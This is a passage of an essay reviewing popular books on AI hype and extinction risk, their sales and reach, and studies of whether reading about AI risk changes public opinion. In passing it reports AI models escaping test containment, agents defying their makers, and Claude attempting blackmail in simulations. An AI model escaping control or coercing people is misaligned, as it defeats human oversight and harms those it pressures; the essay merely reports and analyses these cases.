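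Bender and Hanna teach a more political kind of suspicion. In a favourable review, the journalist Wendy Grossman lists questions they want people to keep asking: how was the system evaluated, whom does it harm, who benefits, and whose data and labour went into it? They also advise against words that make software sound human, such as "hallucination" for an error, and encourage people to refuse a product when necessary.

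Asking these questions would raise concerns about a surveillance system that works perfectly, while testing only its accuracy would not. The questions are less useful for finding out whether something works. Knowing who profits from a claim is a good reason to check it, but it does not show whether the claim is true. For example, Anthropic stood to gain from the news in November 2026 that its model had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, and the proof was correct.

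### Ridicule and useful chatbots

In *Book Review*, written for the legal-research site LLRX, a lawyer thought *The AI Con* was good on data centres' energy use and on the biases that feed hype, but he disliked the rest. He complained that Bender and Hanna put snark above substance, with names such as "mathy maths" for AI, and never acknowledge that generative AI is already valuable. He recommended *AI Snake Oil* instead, largely because it does acknowledge this. Bender and Hanna say in their preface how much they care about citing sources, but he noticed that they quote a professor's optimistic remark about AI in education without naming him, Ethan Mollick, or mentioning his book on the subject.

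His charge that they confuse older predictive software with language models is weaker, because they put the two in separate categories in their first chapter. Publishers Weekly was more favourable but warned that Bender and Hanna sometimes come close to "an undigested series of anecdotes".

Bender and Hanna use their preface to defend the book's jokes. The book grew out of a podcast that began in 2022, when Bender came across a long blog post by a Google researcher that she considered full of hype. Rebutting it in writing seemed exhausting, so she and Hanna mocked it live, like the characters in a television show who heckle bad films. They say that humour sharpens their criticism and that linguistics and sociology strengthen it. By September 2026 they were calling the method "ridicule as praxis".

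None of that addresses people who have found a chatbot useful. According to the LLRX reviewer, the podcast host Alex Kantrowitz told them that ChatGPT had helped him get more out of a short holiday in Paris. They told him to forget about efficiency, look at French newspapers and ask people in Paris for tips, although he does not speak French. Their answer may be good travel advice, but it changes the subject from whether the tool had helped him to whether he should have wanted that kind of help.

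Michael Inzlicht raises a different objection to *AI Snake Oil*, that it sets a standard for machines that people cannot meet. In *Predictive AI is Terrible (just not as terrible as humans)*, he argues that human judgements are inconsistent, heavily biased and nearly impossible to fix. He says the test should be whether predictive AI beats the systems already in use, and he thinks it usually does.

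He is right about the comparison, and a story about one patient in pain cannot settle it. But the evidence on COMPAS suggests a third option. If age and past offences predict reoffending as well as COMPAS does, a court can get the consistency Inzlicht values from a short formula that a defendant can dispute. The formula would still give the three imaginary defendants the same score. A judge could at least listen to them, but might not tell them apart either.

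### What the results of 2026 changed

VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that over ten days in November 2026, AI systems helped produce a series of results, including a machine-verified proof of the 167-year-old Riemann hypothesis. Yudkowsky and Soares had given the same problem to Sable, their fictional AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, credits the proof to Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the version written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, says his fellow researchers are both fascinated and uneasy.

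AI agents have improved almost as fast at paid work. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent scored 2.5% at the time. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2.

These results strain some of the two books' claims and leave others alone.

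| Claim | Main source | Does it need AI to be weak? | Standing at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI is largely a fantasy | *The AI Con* | Yes | Very hard to defend |
| Language models do not understand what they write | *The AI Con* | No | Still disputed, but a poor guide to what they can do |
| Generative AI is useful but unreliable | *AI Snake Oil* | Partly | Clearly useful, and less unreliable than in 2024 |
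| Software predicts individual lives badly | *AI Snake Oil* | No | Proofs and freelance projects do not test it |
| Employers use AI to make jobs worse | *The AI Con* | No | More pressing as AI improves |
| A few companies have too much power | Both | No | More pressing as AI improves |

Bender and Hanna observe that calculators are far better than people at arithmetic, yet nobody sells them as AI. They could likewise say that a program that finds proofs handles symbols superbly but means nothing by them, and a proof written in Lean wouldn't refute this. But readers of *The AI Con* could easily have taken "it doesn't understand" as a reason to expect AI to fail at hard intellectual work. If a system without understanding can help prove the Riemann hypothesis, people can no longer use its lack of understanding to predict what it will fail to do.

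Narayanan and Kapoor's 2022 preview holds up better. They wrote that AI advances fastest where the rules are clear and data are plentiful, as in the board game Go, where a program can generate data by playing against itself. Formal proof has the same features, because a computer can immediately check whether a step is valid. The Remote Labor Index is a harder test of their view, because scores rose steeply even though agents have no automatic way to check whether a client will like a design. Agents are still unreliable. A firm that gave the best agent ten projects like those in the index would get about four acceptable results and would have to inspect all ten to find them.

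In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls colleagues who said twenty years ago that they would panic when AI agents broke out of containment and AI solved major mathematical problems. Both have now happened. He accuses sceptics of a "shell game" in which they reclassify each new achievement as something nobody ever denied AI could do, then name another that would really change their minds. This criticism is fair to sceptics whose case rested on what AI could not do, but less fair to Narayanan and Kapoor, who acknowledged AI's rapid progress in 2024 and objected on other grounds.

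Improvements in AI strengthen the arguments about labour but also change them. Bender and Hanna describe employers who replace good work with shoddy imitations because they believe the sales pitch. When AI's work is as good as a freelancer's in four projects out of ten, the freelancer has more to fear, and hype explains less of the threat. Better AI also makes the companies that own it more powerful.

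### AI as normal technology

*AI Snake Oil* focused on the AI products of the day. "AI as Normal Technology", an April 2025 essay by the same authors, is about where AI is heading. They write in their newsletter, which they renamed after the essay, that it quickly became the most influential thing either of them had done. They planned to finish a book-length version in late 2026 and publish it in 2027.

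The essay develops ideas from the extinction chapter. According to the law-review site Jotwell, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between invention (making a new model), innovation (using it in a product), and diffusion (the product's spread). They count most of what has happened in generative AI so far as invention. In slides for a talk, Narayanan warned that evaluating a model does not show whether products built on it are useful. He and Kapoor also call the usual idea of superintelligence "incoherent." For catastrophic risks, they recommend resilience, meaning a society that can withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source.

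The November proofs therefore count as invention and do not refute the thesis. Events in mathematics even offer it some support, because a leading computer-science conference was still working out how to adapt after machines had produced the proofs. When Aaronson introduced Braverman's essay, he asked readers to fill in a survey on how the conference should adapt to a "post-superhuman-theorem-prover world".

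But if every new model counts as invention, the theory is hard to refute by pointing to any model. Barnett and colleagues made a similar complaint about MIRI, that no safe system could ever count as evidence against it. The fair test is how soon firms hand over whole jobs to AI, and whether the obstacles Narayanan and Kapoor describe slow that adoption. The two have also made some claims that can be checked against events. In June 2026 they wrote that AI had not replaced software engineers "and won't", and in August that AI agents "can't yet" do open-ended AI research. The August claim is more cautious, and they based it on two case studies.

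Interest in their essay surged in 2025 after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users, but in AI as Normal Technology they warned these new sympathisers that one product was a poor reason to revise a view of AI's whole trajectory. By the same reasoning, one proof would be a poor reason to reject their position, but a year of proofs together with the rise in the Remote Labor Index would be a stronger one.

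Some critics of AI dislike the essay for the opposite reason. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, Watters (2026) told a university audience in November that calling AI "normal" is, rhetorically at least, very different from calling it snake oil. People expose snake oil, but they get used to normal things. The philosopher Dan Williams is closer to the essay's view. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) separates the direction in which people expect AI to go from the speed and scale they expect, so a sceptic who follows him can dispute the timetable and still accept the trend. He writes that it would be nice, but wrong, to dismiss believers in imminent superintelligence as charlatans.

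### A reading list against "doomerism"

Bender and Hanna have changed their position much less. On 17 September 2026, during a month of public alarm about AI, they and their colleague Decca Muldowney published a list of things to read, watch and hear. They wrote that a "Doomerist tempest has escaped its teacup" and that policymakers who should know better were falling for Big Tech's own story. The first item is *The AI Con*, which calls the evidence for the doomers' scenarios thin or "even nonexistent". The list also includes Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, a reported history of OpenAI, and Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever*, on the ideology behind the industry.

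It was easier to call the risk "nonexistent" in 2024, before models broke out of test environments in the summer of 2026. Those breakouts do not show that AI will kill everyone, but they are relevant to one step of MIRI's argument. The list addresses them by recommending Eryk Salvaggio's article "Models Don't Go Rogue", which rejects the idea that OpenAI's models "escaped containment". *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) similarly blames "broken metaphors" for both the panic about rogue minds and the utopian hype. Better words would help people see which company built the system and failed to contain it, but they would not change what the system did.

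The list appeared two months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so it could not take the proof into account. Bender and colleagues explain that they wrote it because friends, neighbours and relatives had been asking them what was going on and hoping for some reassurance. It was not an answer to reviewers.

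## Who reads these books, and how their claims reach everyone else

In its first week, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* ranked seventh on The New York Times's combined print and e-book nonfiction list and eighth on its hardcover one. By the usual industry count, American shops sold fewer than 10,000 hardcover copies of it that week. The United States has about 260 million adults, so nearly everyone who has heard the book's claim heard it somewhere other than the book.

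### How many copies

Publishers rarely release sales figures, so outsiders mostly rely on BookScan, a service of the research firm Circana. Friedman (2026), in *Why Book Sales Figures Are So Hard to Interpret*, explains that BookScan counts only print copies sold through American retailers, such as bookshops, online stores and large general stores. It misses e-books, audiobooks and sales abroad.

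BookScan's lists still put an upper limit on early hardcover sales of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which came out on 16 September 2025. It was not among the ten bestselling nonfiction hardcovers that Publishers Weekly (2025) listed for the week ending 20 September. David McCullough's *History Matters* was ninth. The next week's list, Publishers Weekly's *Hardcover Frontlist Nonfiction* (2025), gives McCullough's book 15,205 total sales, 5,988 of them in the second week, so it sold about 9,200 copies in the first. Yudkowsky and Soares's book sold no more than that in its first week. In its second week it missed the top 25, where last place sold 3,694 copies, so its two-week total was below about 12,900.

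A book can be eighth on the Times list and outside the Publishers Weekly top ten because the Times ranks cookbooks and self-help separately. Such titles took five of the top ten places in Publishers Weekly, so a book ranked eighth in the Times would have been roughly thirteenth in Publishers Weekly.

A ranking also depends on what else is on sale. The 9,200 copies that earned ninth place in one week would have earned twelfth in the next, when Kamala Harris's memoir came out and sold 170,124. First-week sales also include months of pre-orders. *New York Times Hardcover Nonfiction Bestsellers* (2025) shows that the book had dropped out of the top fifteen by the list of 19 October, which covers sales up to 4 October. A high first-week ranking lets the publisher print "bestseller" on the cover permanently. It is good evidence that many people were waiting for a book, but little evidence of how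 many will eventually read it.

*AI Snake Oil* still sold well compared with most books. Friedman notes that people tend to greatly overestimate book sales, and cites a BookScan figure that 98% of the books publishers released in 2020 sold fewer than 5,000 copies. About a week after publication, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in *FAQ about the book and our writing process* that theirs had sold around 8,000, though that count may include formats BookScan leaves out. For comparison, Joe Biden's memoir sold about 21,000 print copies in its first week in November 2026, which AP's *Sales for Biden memoir fall far short of books by Obama, Clinton* (2026) treated as a disappointment.

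The evidence for the other two books is less direct. A bookshop's page for Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) lists it as a New York Times bestseller with several prizes, including the National Book Critics Circle Award, but prizes are even less useful than rankings for estimating how many copies were sold. *The AI Con* appeared in the same New York Times review as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and more people probably saw its title there than have bought the book.

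In *How many copies of Yudkowsky and Soares' book will be sold*, a market on the play-money prediction site Manifold, traders put a 78% chance on worldwide first-year sales of between 20,000 and 99,999 copies. One trader guessed that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, an earlier popular book about AI, had each sold 50,000 to 100,000 copies in their first year. The site also displayed an "expected" figure of 201,991 copies. This average is about as misleading as the mean probability of extinction in a poll, because roughly a third of it comes from outcomes of over a million sales, to which traders gave a combined chance of only 2%.

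### What direct reading can do to a poll

Suppose that R people out of N adults read a book, and that reading it raises the share of them who hold some belief by d percentage points. The national share then rises by R × d ÷ N. With 200,000 readers, a shift of 10 points and 260 million adults, that comes to

200,000 × 10 ÷ 260,000,000 ≈ 0.008 points.

The number of readers and the size of the shift are illustrative, and both are generous. Manifold's traders thought sales of 200,000 unlikely, many buyers never finish a book, and 10 points is a large shift for any text to cause. Even so, only 20,000 people would have changed their minds. A poll of 1,320 adults, the size of one of Annenberg's, would include one reader on average, too few to detect the book's effect.

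Even much higher sales would barely change the national figure. Mel Robbins's self-help book *The Let Them Theory* topped Publishers Weekly's list the week Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out, and by late September it had sold 2.2 million copies that year. If a book about AI sold as well and moved every buyer by 10 points, the national figure would rise by less than a tenth of a point. A one-point rise would take 26 million such readers.

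Between April 2024 and December 2025, the share of respondents to the Existential Risk Observatory's survey who named AI as a likely cause of extinction rose from 15% to 24%. Among all adults, a rise of that size would be about 23 million people. The book came out near the end of that period, but even if all 200,000 of the imagined readers had started naming AI because of it, they would account for less than 0.1 percentage points of the nine-point rise.

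So if books have moved public opinion visibly, they did it mainly through people who never read them. But the same formula limits this indirect effect. A few minutes of talk should persuade less than a whole book, so an interview might move its listeners by one point. If 20 million adults heard it, public opinion would shift by 0.08 points, still far too small to see. To shift opinion visibly, a claim would have to reach much of the country repeatedly, or reach a few people who can change what everybody else hears about.

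### From the book to people who never open it

MIRI was counting on other people to spread its message. In *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” release day!*, MIRI said that a main goal was to get people talking, "Not just policymakers and technical folks, but everyone." MIRI could already point to a good deal of coverage. Kevin Roose had profiled Yudkowsky in The New York Times and interviewed him on the podcast *Hard Fork*. Soares had appeared on *War Room*, the podcast of Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist. The Atlantic had published an edited excerpt from the book's second chapter.

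How much of the book's argument people see depends on where they read about it. The Atlantic's readers got several pages of the authors' own reasoning, while readers of a review get whatever the reviewer finds most telling. Kraus's review for Lawfare, a site about law and national security, begins with a 2022 April Fool's Day post in which a MIRI co-founder announced that the organisation's new strategy was "death with dignity". Someone who stopped reading there would learn that MIRI is very pessimistic, but not why.

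The book's title reaches more people than anything else in it. The bookshop Tattered Cover notes that the book made the year's-best lists of The New Yorker and The Guardian, and a person skimming such a list sees five or six words about each entry. Here those words state the book's conclusion without its conditions, and their bluntness can put readers off. Jeremy Williams, who usually writes about living sustainably, did read the book, but he opened his *Book Review* in November 2026 by saying that it had not been on his reading list and that its title was hyperbolic.

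Famous endorsers reach people who would never look at a review. In their anniversary post, *One Year Closer* (2026), Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien name the television host Whoopi Goldberg, Bannon, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio among those who praised the book. Few Americans trust both Goldberg and Bannon, so each can vouch for the book to an audience that would ignore the other.

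People can praise a book without agreeing with it. In the comment MIRI published, Bengio calls the book a "thought-provoking scenario" that helps bring out critical risks. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, called it worth reading "to understand the basic case" for why many people see superintelligence as uniquely risky. Neither says in these comments that everyone will die. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, went much further and called the book definitive. Anyone who sees only the list of names is likely to assume that everyone on it agrees with the title.

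Politicians are the audience in which a few readers are most likely to have a large effect. Representative Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, held the book up in Congress in January 2026. An activist's post, *Today might be my last birthday*, says it has become possible to get some people in governments to listen to scientists about extinction. The activist partly credits the book's endorsements from important people, along with the scientists' one-sentence statement of 2023 and Geoffrey Hinton's Nobel Prize. This is a campaigner's impression of a few conversations, and it can't separate the book's effect from that of the other two, since anyone making the case could cite all three by late 2025.

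Other evidence from Congress points to a different cause. An account on Rep. Min's official website describes a gathering in spring 2026 at which many lawmakers worried openly about AI. They brought up Anthropic's announcement that its model Mythos could get past the defences of banks and government agencies. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, accepted that AI was not going away and asked whether anyone on the panel feared where it was leading. Some of those present may have read Yudkowsky and Soares, or heard Soares on *War Room*, but Anthropic's announcement about its own product seems enough to explain their worry.

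The remaining routes are small and slow. MIRI wrote discussion questions for reading groups and offered to help organise them, possibly with copies of the book. Aaronson hosted Soares at the University of Texas at Austin in February 2026 for a short talk and a long round of questions. The Center for AI Safety's *Why “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” matters* offers a summary of the book to people who join its mailing list. For the anniversary, the authors gave away 1,000 e-books. A thousand readers would add about 0.00004 points to the national figure if each moved by 10 points, so the giveaway makes sense only if some of them persuade others. Critics of the industry hold similar gatherings, such as a public book club on *Empire of AI* listed on Meetup.

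### Journalists' books about the companies

Several journalists have written reported stories about the people building AI, which offer an alternative to books that argue about extinction or attack AI hype. People who read them mainly for the characters also encounter claims about AI risk.

Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* is a history of OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Its position is closer to Bender and Hanna's than to MIRI's, but reviewers took different messages from it. On Hao's page of reviews, Jacobin credits her with showing that it is wrong to dwell on hypothetical futures when AI already causes so many problems, while Vulture praises her account of the "catastrophic places" where OpenAI and ChatGPT will probably take us. Someone who saw only one of these lines could take the book for an extinction warning or for an argument against such warnings, depending on which line they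 saw. TIME wrote that Hao was "fundamentally shaping" how many people see OpenAI. That may be true, but it is a magazine's judgement, and people can think less of OpenAI without changing their minds about extinction.

In *Obsolete*, Garrison Lovely tries to bring the two camps together. The book's website uses the term "false binaries" for choices such as whether AI is a bubble or humanity's last invention, and whether it is an existing harm or an existential threat. The subtitle describes a trillion-dollar race to replace people "and How to Stop It", so Lovely shares MIRI's wish to halt the race. Like Hao, he mainly criticizes the industry. The translator who distrusts AI companies and thinks extinction is science fiction might well pick up *Obsolete* for its attack on the companies and find in it the argument that AI could cause extinction.

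Lovely's *Obsolete* also provides the clearest example of a reader passing on a book's claims. Greg Conti, who teaches politics at Princeton and is an editor at large of the magazine Compact, said that the book "had a profound effect on me". The website's list of press coverage includes two articles by him from July 2026, one in Compact and one in The Free Press. A writer persuaded by a book can reach more people through a column than the book reaches through a month of sales. In contrast, another endorser, the New York legislator Alex Bores, wrote the state's RAISE Act, a law on AI safety, before *Obsolete* appeared, so his praise shows that the book suits people who already want regulation.

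Kevin Roose, who had previously relayed other people's arguments, published his own book, *The AGI Chronicles*, in the autumn of 2026. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which usually means a system about as capable as a person across most kinds of mental work. CBS News' *Kevin Roose on AI* describes the book as an inside history of the race to build superintelligence, whereas *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues for ending that race. CBS tied its interview to a "barrage of reports" about AI agents defying the people who made them. Such news helps sell books about AI, so a rise in sales alongside a rise in worry would not show that the books caused the worry.

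### Who picks up which book

People tend to choose books they expect to agree with. This selection effect was built into the launch of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Eliezer and I wrote a book* describes it as a short book for a broad audience, but Soares was writing on a forum whose members had been reading Yudkowsky for years. In August 2025, MIRI employee peterbarnett (2025) posted *Consider Preordering If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on another sympathetic forum, urging members to order early and assuring those who found Yudkowsky's usual style arrogant that this book was more measured. MIRI told supporters that the first week mattered a lot and suggested buying extra copies as Christmas gifts. The buyers behind the ranking were therefore disproportionately people who already agreed with the book, and the copies they gave away may have persuaded more people than the copies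 they kept.

Reading lists sort readers in the same way. In Nautilus' *Essential Reading in an Era of AI Doomsaying* (2026), the philosopher Shannon Vallor recommends ten books, half of them fiction, to readers who are tired of hearing that AI will kill everyone or wreck the climate. She does think AI is dangerous to people's ability to think and act for themselves, though "maybe not to all human life." One of her choices, Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever*, is also on the list that Bender, Hanna and Muldowney published two months earlier. Readers who turn to either list for reassurance will find Becker's attack on Silicon Valley's apocalyptic ideas, while those who sign up with the Center for AI Safety will get a summary of Yudkowsky and Soares.

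*Millions of online book co-purchases reveal partisan differences in the consumption of science*, by Feng Shi, Michael Macy and colleagues (2017), provides harder evidence of such sorting for science books in general. The researchers looked at which science books people bought along with political ones. Buyers of liberal books leaned towards basic sciences such as physics and zoology, and buyers of conservative books towards applied fields such as medicine and criminology. The study measured politics rather than beliefs about technology, and its data predate ChatGPT. The sorting could be weaker for AI books, because the parties did not differ much in their fear of extinction until recently, or stronger, because readers can so easily tell the books' conclusions from their titles.

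A book's influence is easy to overestimate because many of its readers may already agree with it. The Argument found that 27% of voters think extinction from AI is likely. Suppose, with invented figures, that 70% of the people who buy a book about extinction already think so, and that 75% think so after reading it. A survey comparing readers with voters would show a gap of 48 points, which could be mistaken for the book's effect. Reading the book would account for only 5 of those points.

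Selection also leaves a book fewer readers to persuade. If 70% agree before they start, a shift of 10 points requires a third of the rest to change sides, so the 10 points in the reach calculation look even more generous. Readers who already agreed may still become more willing to give money, write to a politician or lend the book to a colleague, but a survey question about belief wouldn't measure those changes.

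Some readers seek out both sides. Williams had been reading positive and negative takes on AI all year when he got to Yudkowsky and Soares. But such readers are also unusual, and probably more open to persuasion than a typical adult. To measure how a text affects people who would never have chosen it, researchers have to assign it to readers at random.

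## Experiments on whether reading about AI risk changes minds

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that randomly assigned people to read a book about AI. Researchers have instead tested talks, articles, videos and short arguments, usually by questioning people immediately before and after. Participants' estimates of the danger tend to rise by a few percentage points. It is less clear whether the material caused the rise, or whether any of the rise remains a month later.

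### An evening at Harvard

In the study most closely tied to a book, Nate Soares and Greg Kestin polled an audience online before and after a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. About 180 people attended the event on 11 March 2026. Soares made his case in about 13 minutes. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes, using objections he had gathered from colleagues and from people in AI safety, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports the results.

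Their main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of power, if companies carried on largely unimpeded. People picked one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and Kestin and Soares calculated averages from the midpoints. Among the 89 people they could match across both surveys, the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people chose a higher range the second time, six chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one.

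| Had heard about AI existential risk before | People | Went up | Went down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

People who knew little about the subject moved most, which makes sense because more of what Soares said was new to them. But the groups are tiny. The fall among experts comes from two people, and Kestin and Soares call the evidence for it weak. They also asked about prior knowledge only after the event. People who found the talk eye-opening might have underestimated how much they had known, and people who were unmoved might have overestimated it, which alone could produce the pattern in the table.

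The study's abstract emphasises the median, which rose from 50% to 70% because the middle person's answer moved up one range. With only seven possible answers, the median can't move by a small amount, so its 20-point rise sounds like a much bigger change than 6.4 points. A better measure of how many people changed their view is the share who put the risk at 40% or more, which rose from 57% to 65%. That 8-point rise is close to the 10 points generously assumed for a book's readers in the earlier reach calculation.

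Chance is a poor explanation for the rise. According to Kestin and Soares, 29 rises and six falls are 3,734 times as likely if people tended to move up as if they were equally likely to move up or down. But that figure doesn't show why they moved up.

To measure how much of the 6.4-point rise Soares's event caused, the study needed a control group of people who answered the same questions at the same times but didn't hear the talk. For example, a second audience could have answered before and after a lecture on black holes. If their estimates had risen by 2 points, perhaps because the first survey made them think more about the subject, Soares's event would have been responsible for only 4.4 of the 6.4 points. Kestin and Soares discuss the study's limitations at some length but do not mention the missing control group.

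The researchers acknowledge that the audience was self-selected. Its members already put the risk at 50.5% on average, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Before the talk, 93% agreed with the scientists' 2023 statement that reducing this risk should be a global priority. In a student association's 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, about 40% agreed with the same statement. Only four of the 89 people in the matched sample were undergraduates, so the study provides little evidence about students, let alone Americans in general.

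Selection also occurred during the evening, because 40 people answered the first survey but not the second. If some of them left early because they were unimpressed, the results from the remaining 89 would make the event look more persuasive than it was.

Demand effects are also likely, because the audience answered the same question again right after spending an hour with Soares, and anyone could tell which answers he hoped for. The poll was anonymous, which Kestin and Soares say reduces the pressure but doesn't remove it.

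Soares co-wrote the book, gave the talk, co-wrote the study and runs MIRI, which campaigns for the policy the book recommends. Kestin moderated the event. The two men also chose the questions, the comparisons and which figure to put first. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, and they did publish the awkward result among experts, but a repeat by researchers with no stake in the book would be more convincing.

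The share of the audience who were very or completely confident in their estimate also rose, from 17% to 28%, and confidence grew most among people who had known little beforehand. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people really had updated their beliefs. But a fluent speaker could equally have produced the increase, since an hour is a short time in which to become much more certain about humanity's future.

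### Articles about catastrophe

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, used a stronger design, though mainly to test whether describing AI in human terms matters, as Bender and Hanna believe. Between January and May 2026, they paid Americans on Prolific $16.50 each to answer questions, read seven or eight pages of articles, and answer more questions. They excluded people with a background in computing and anyone who got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right, which left 815 participants. The US National Science Foundation and a South Korean government research programme funded the work.

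Four groups read neutral explanations of either large language models, the technology behind chatbots, or recommendation systems, which choose what a website shows next. Each explanation came in two versions, one describing the system in human-like terms and the other in plainer terms. For instance, readers of the human-like version read that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while readers of the plainer one read that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

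The wording made little difference. When Hou and colleagues combined the two subjects, 12 of their 13 measures favoured the conclusion that the human-like version had no meaningful effect, and the other was inconclusive. This is some evidence against Bender and Hanna's worry about vocabulary, but it is limited because participants took 38 minutes on average to do the whole task, while the public has been hearing for years that AI "thinks" and "learns". Hou and colleagues acknowledge that repeated exposure could have an effect their study would miss.

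The 97 members of a fifth group, which the researchers called "Doomsday", read excerpts from a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, a New York Times report on Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, and Anthropic's account of simulations in which its model Claude tried to blackmail an executive. The researchers included this group to check that a single session could change anyone's mind.

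The table shows any change in the Doomsday readers' answers on each measure. The last column gives the Bayes factor, which is how many times better the data fit a real change than no change. Hou and colleagues treat values above 3 as evidence of a change, values below 1/3 as evidence of no change, and values in between as inconclusive.

| Measure | Change after reading | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|
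| AI's effect on society is positive (five-point scale) | −0.40 | 147,324 |
| Testing can make AI safe (five-point scale) | −0.32 | 36.9 |
| AI will replace human experts | +9 points | 2.6 |
| Would prefer AI to a human doctor | −6 points | 0.80 |
| Would prefer AI to human teachers | −4 points | 0.71 |
| Humans may lose control of AI (five-point scale) | −0.14 | 0.68 |
| AI will be as good as human teachers | +4 points | 0.55 |
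| AI can be an adequate substitute for human contact | −3 points | 0.51 |
| Rank of the AI itself when blaming someone for harm | −0.07 | 0.45 |
| AI will be as good as human doctors | −4 points | 0.45 |
| Rank of the developer | +0.05 | 0.31 |
| Rank of the user | +0.02 | 0.21 |
| The six questions on replacing people, combined | 0 | 0.14 |

(For blame, people ranked the three parties from 1, most responsible, to 3, so a negative change means more blame.)

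The articles clearly changed answers on two measures, leaving readers with a worse view of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing. Three other measures showed evidence of no change, and the remaining eight were inconclusive. Hou and colleagues write that people's views were "highly sensitive" to these articles, a description that fits the first two measures much better than the other eleven. Even the largest shift, 0.40, is only a tenth of the scale's full range.

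The Doomsday readers' agreement fell in the loss-of-control row, even though they had just read about AI escaping human control, because the researchers used different statements before and after the reading. The earlier statements were easy to accept, such as that people may come to rely too much on AI. The later ones were more drastic, such as that humans may one day be unable to turn advanced AI off. Agreement therefore fell in all five groups, but by only 0.14 among the Doomsday readers, compared with about 0.35 among people who read about language models and about 0.72 among those who read about recommendation systems.

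Hou and colleagues compared the Doomsday readers only with their own earlier answers. But they assigned people to the five groups at random, so the other four can serve as a rough control. Compared with people who read neutral articles about language models, the Doomsday readers were about 0.2 points more worried about losing control. On society and on safety testing, the gap widens to about half a point each because the neutral readers became slightly more positive. The comparison isn't perfect, since the comprehension test removed 3% of the Doomsday readers and up to 19% of another group.

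The randomized experiment suggests that articles about catastrophe can worsen people's opinion of AI, at least for an hour. Participants were not asked how likely they thought extinction was, so the study does not show whether the articles would have changed the figure that most polls on existential risk report.

### Two older tests

In 2023 Alexia Georgiadis, a researcher at the Existential Risk Observatory, tested the kind of news items that most people come across. The organization's *Paper Summary* describes ten surveys, each of 50 American or Dutch volunteers from Prolific. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, looked at one item, and estimated again. The items included a CNN video of Stephen Hawking's warning, a video of Elon Musk, and a 500-word Vox article explaining the danger. Across all 500 people the average estimate rose from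 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos raised it 4.8 points more than articles did.

That rise of 6.8 points is very close to Harvard's 6.4, but the two studies share their main weaknesses. The Existential Risk Observatory had no control group either, and it campaigns to raise public awareness of AI risk. Its participants answered a question about extinction, watched someone warn of extinction and then answered the question again, so the purpose of the study was obvious.

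The summary also reports that awareness rose in 40% of participants on average, and in up to 64% for some items. Georgiadis counted a success whenever a person moved AI up their ranking of likely causes of extinction or named it for the first time. She counted a fall as "no effect". If a video was useless and rankings changed at random, with 20% of viewers moving AI up and 20% moving it down, her measure would still show that the video had raised awareness in 20% of viewers. The average estimate doesn't have this problem, because falls cancel rises.

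AI Impacts, which ran the large survey of AI researchers, also tested written arguments on the public. Its *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* covers four polls with about 570 people in total, 500 of them in the main one. Each person estimated the probability that advanced AI would cause extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered, then read one of eleven arguments and gave a new estimate. In the main poll, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The real arguments raised the average estimate by about 1.3 percentage points.

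One of the eleven arguments was a dummy. It opened like the others, with a threat to humanity, but then said only that AI might contribute a lot to producing music. Two of the real arguments were even worse at raising estimates, and people rated the dummy the third most compelling. The Harvard event and the Existential Risk Observatory had no such check, and the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to persuade the public by argument. Some of the changes in estimates were noise. People who answered with a slider moved more in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice. One participant rated an argument four out of five for persuasiveness but cut their estimate from 26% to zero.

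In the first poll, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument. Unexpectedly, 21 of the 40 respondents lowered their estimates, while only seven raised them and 12 did not change them. When the researchers removed the counterarguments in later rounds, more people raised their estimates than lowered them. The first sample was very small, but a ratio of three to one is unlikely to be pure chance.

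Soares's audience also heard objections, and their estimates still went up. The difference may be that he could answer each objection, whereas respondents to the AI Impacts poll read the counterarguments last, with no reply. One reader of the post proposed testing this by adding a reply to each counterargument. If this explanation is right, a book that answers objections has an advantage over a short article that ignores them, but only until its readers come across a hostile review.

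### Texts that play the danger down

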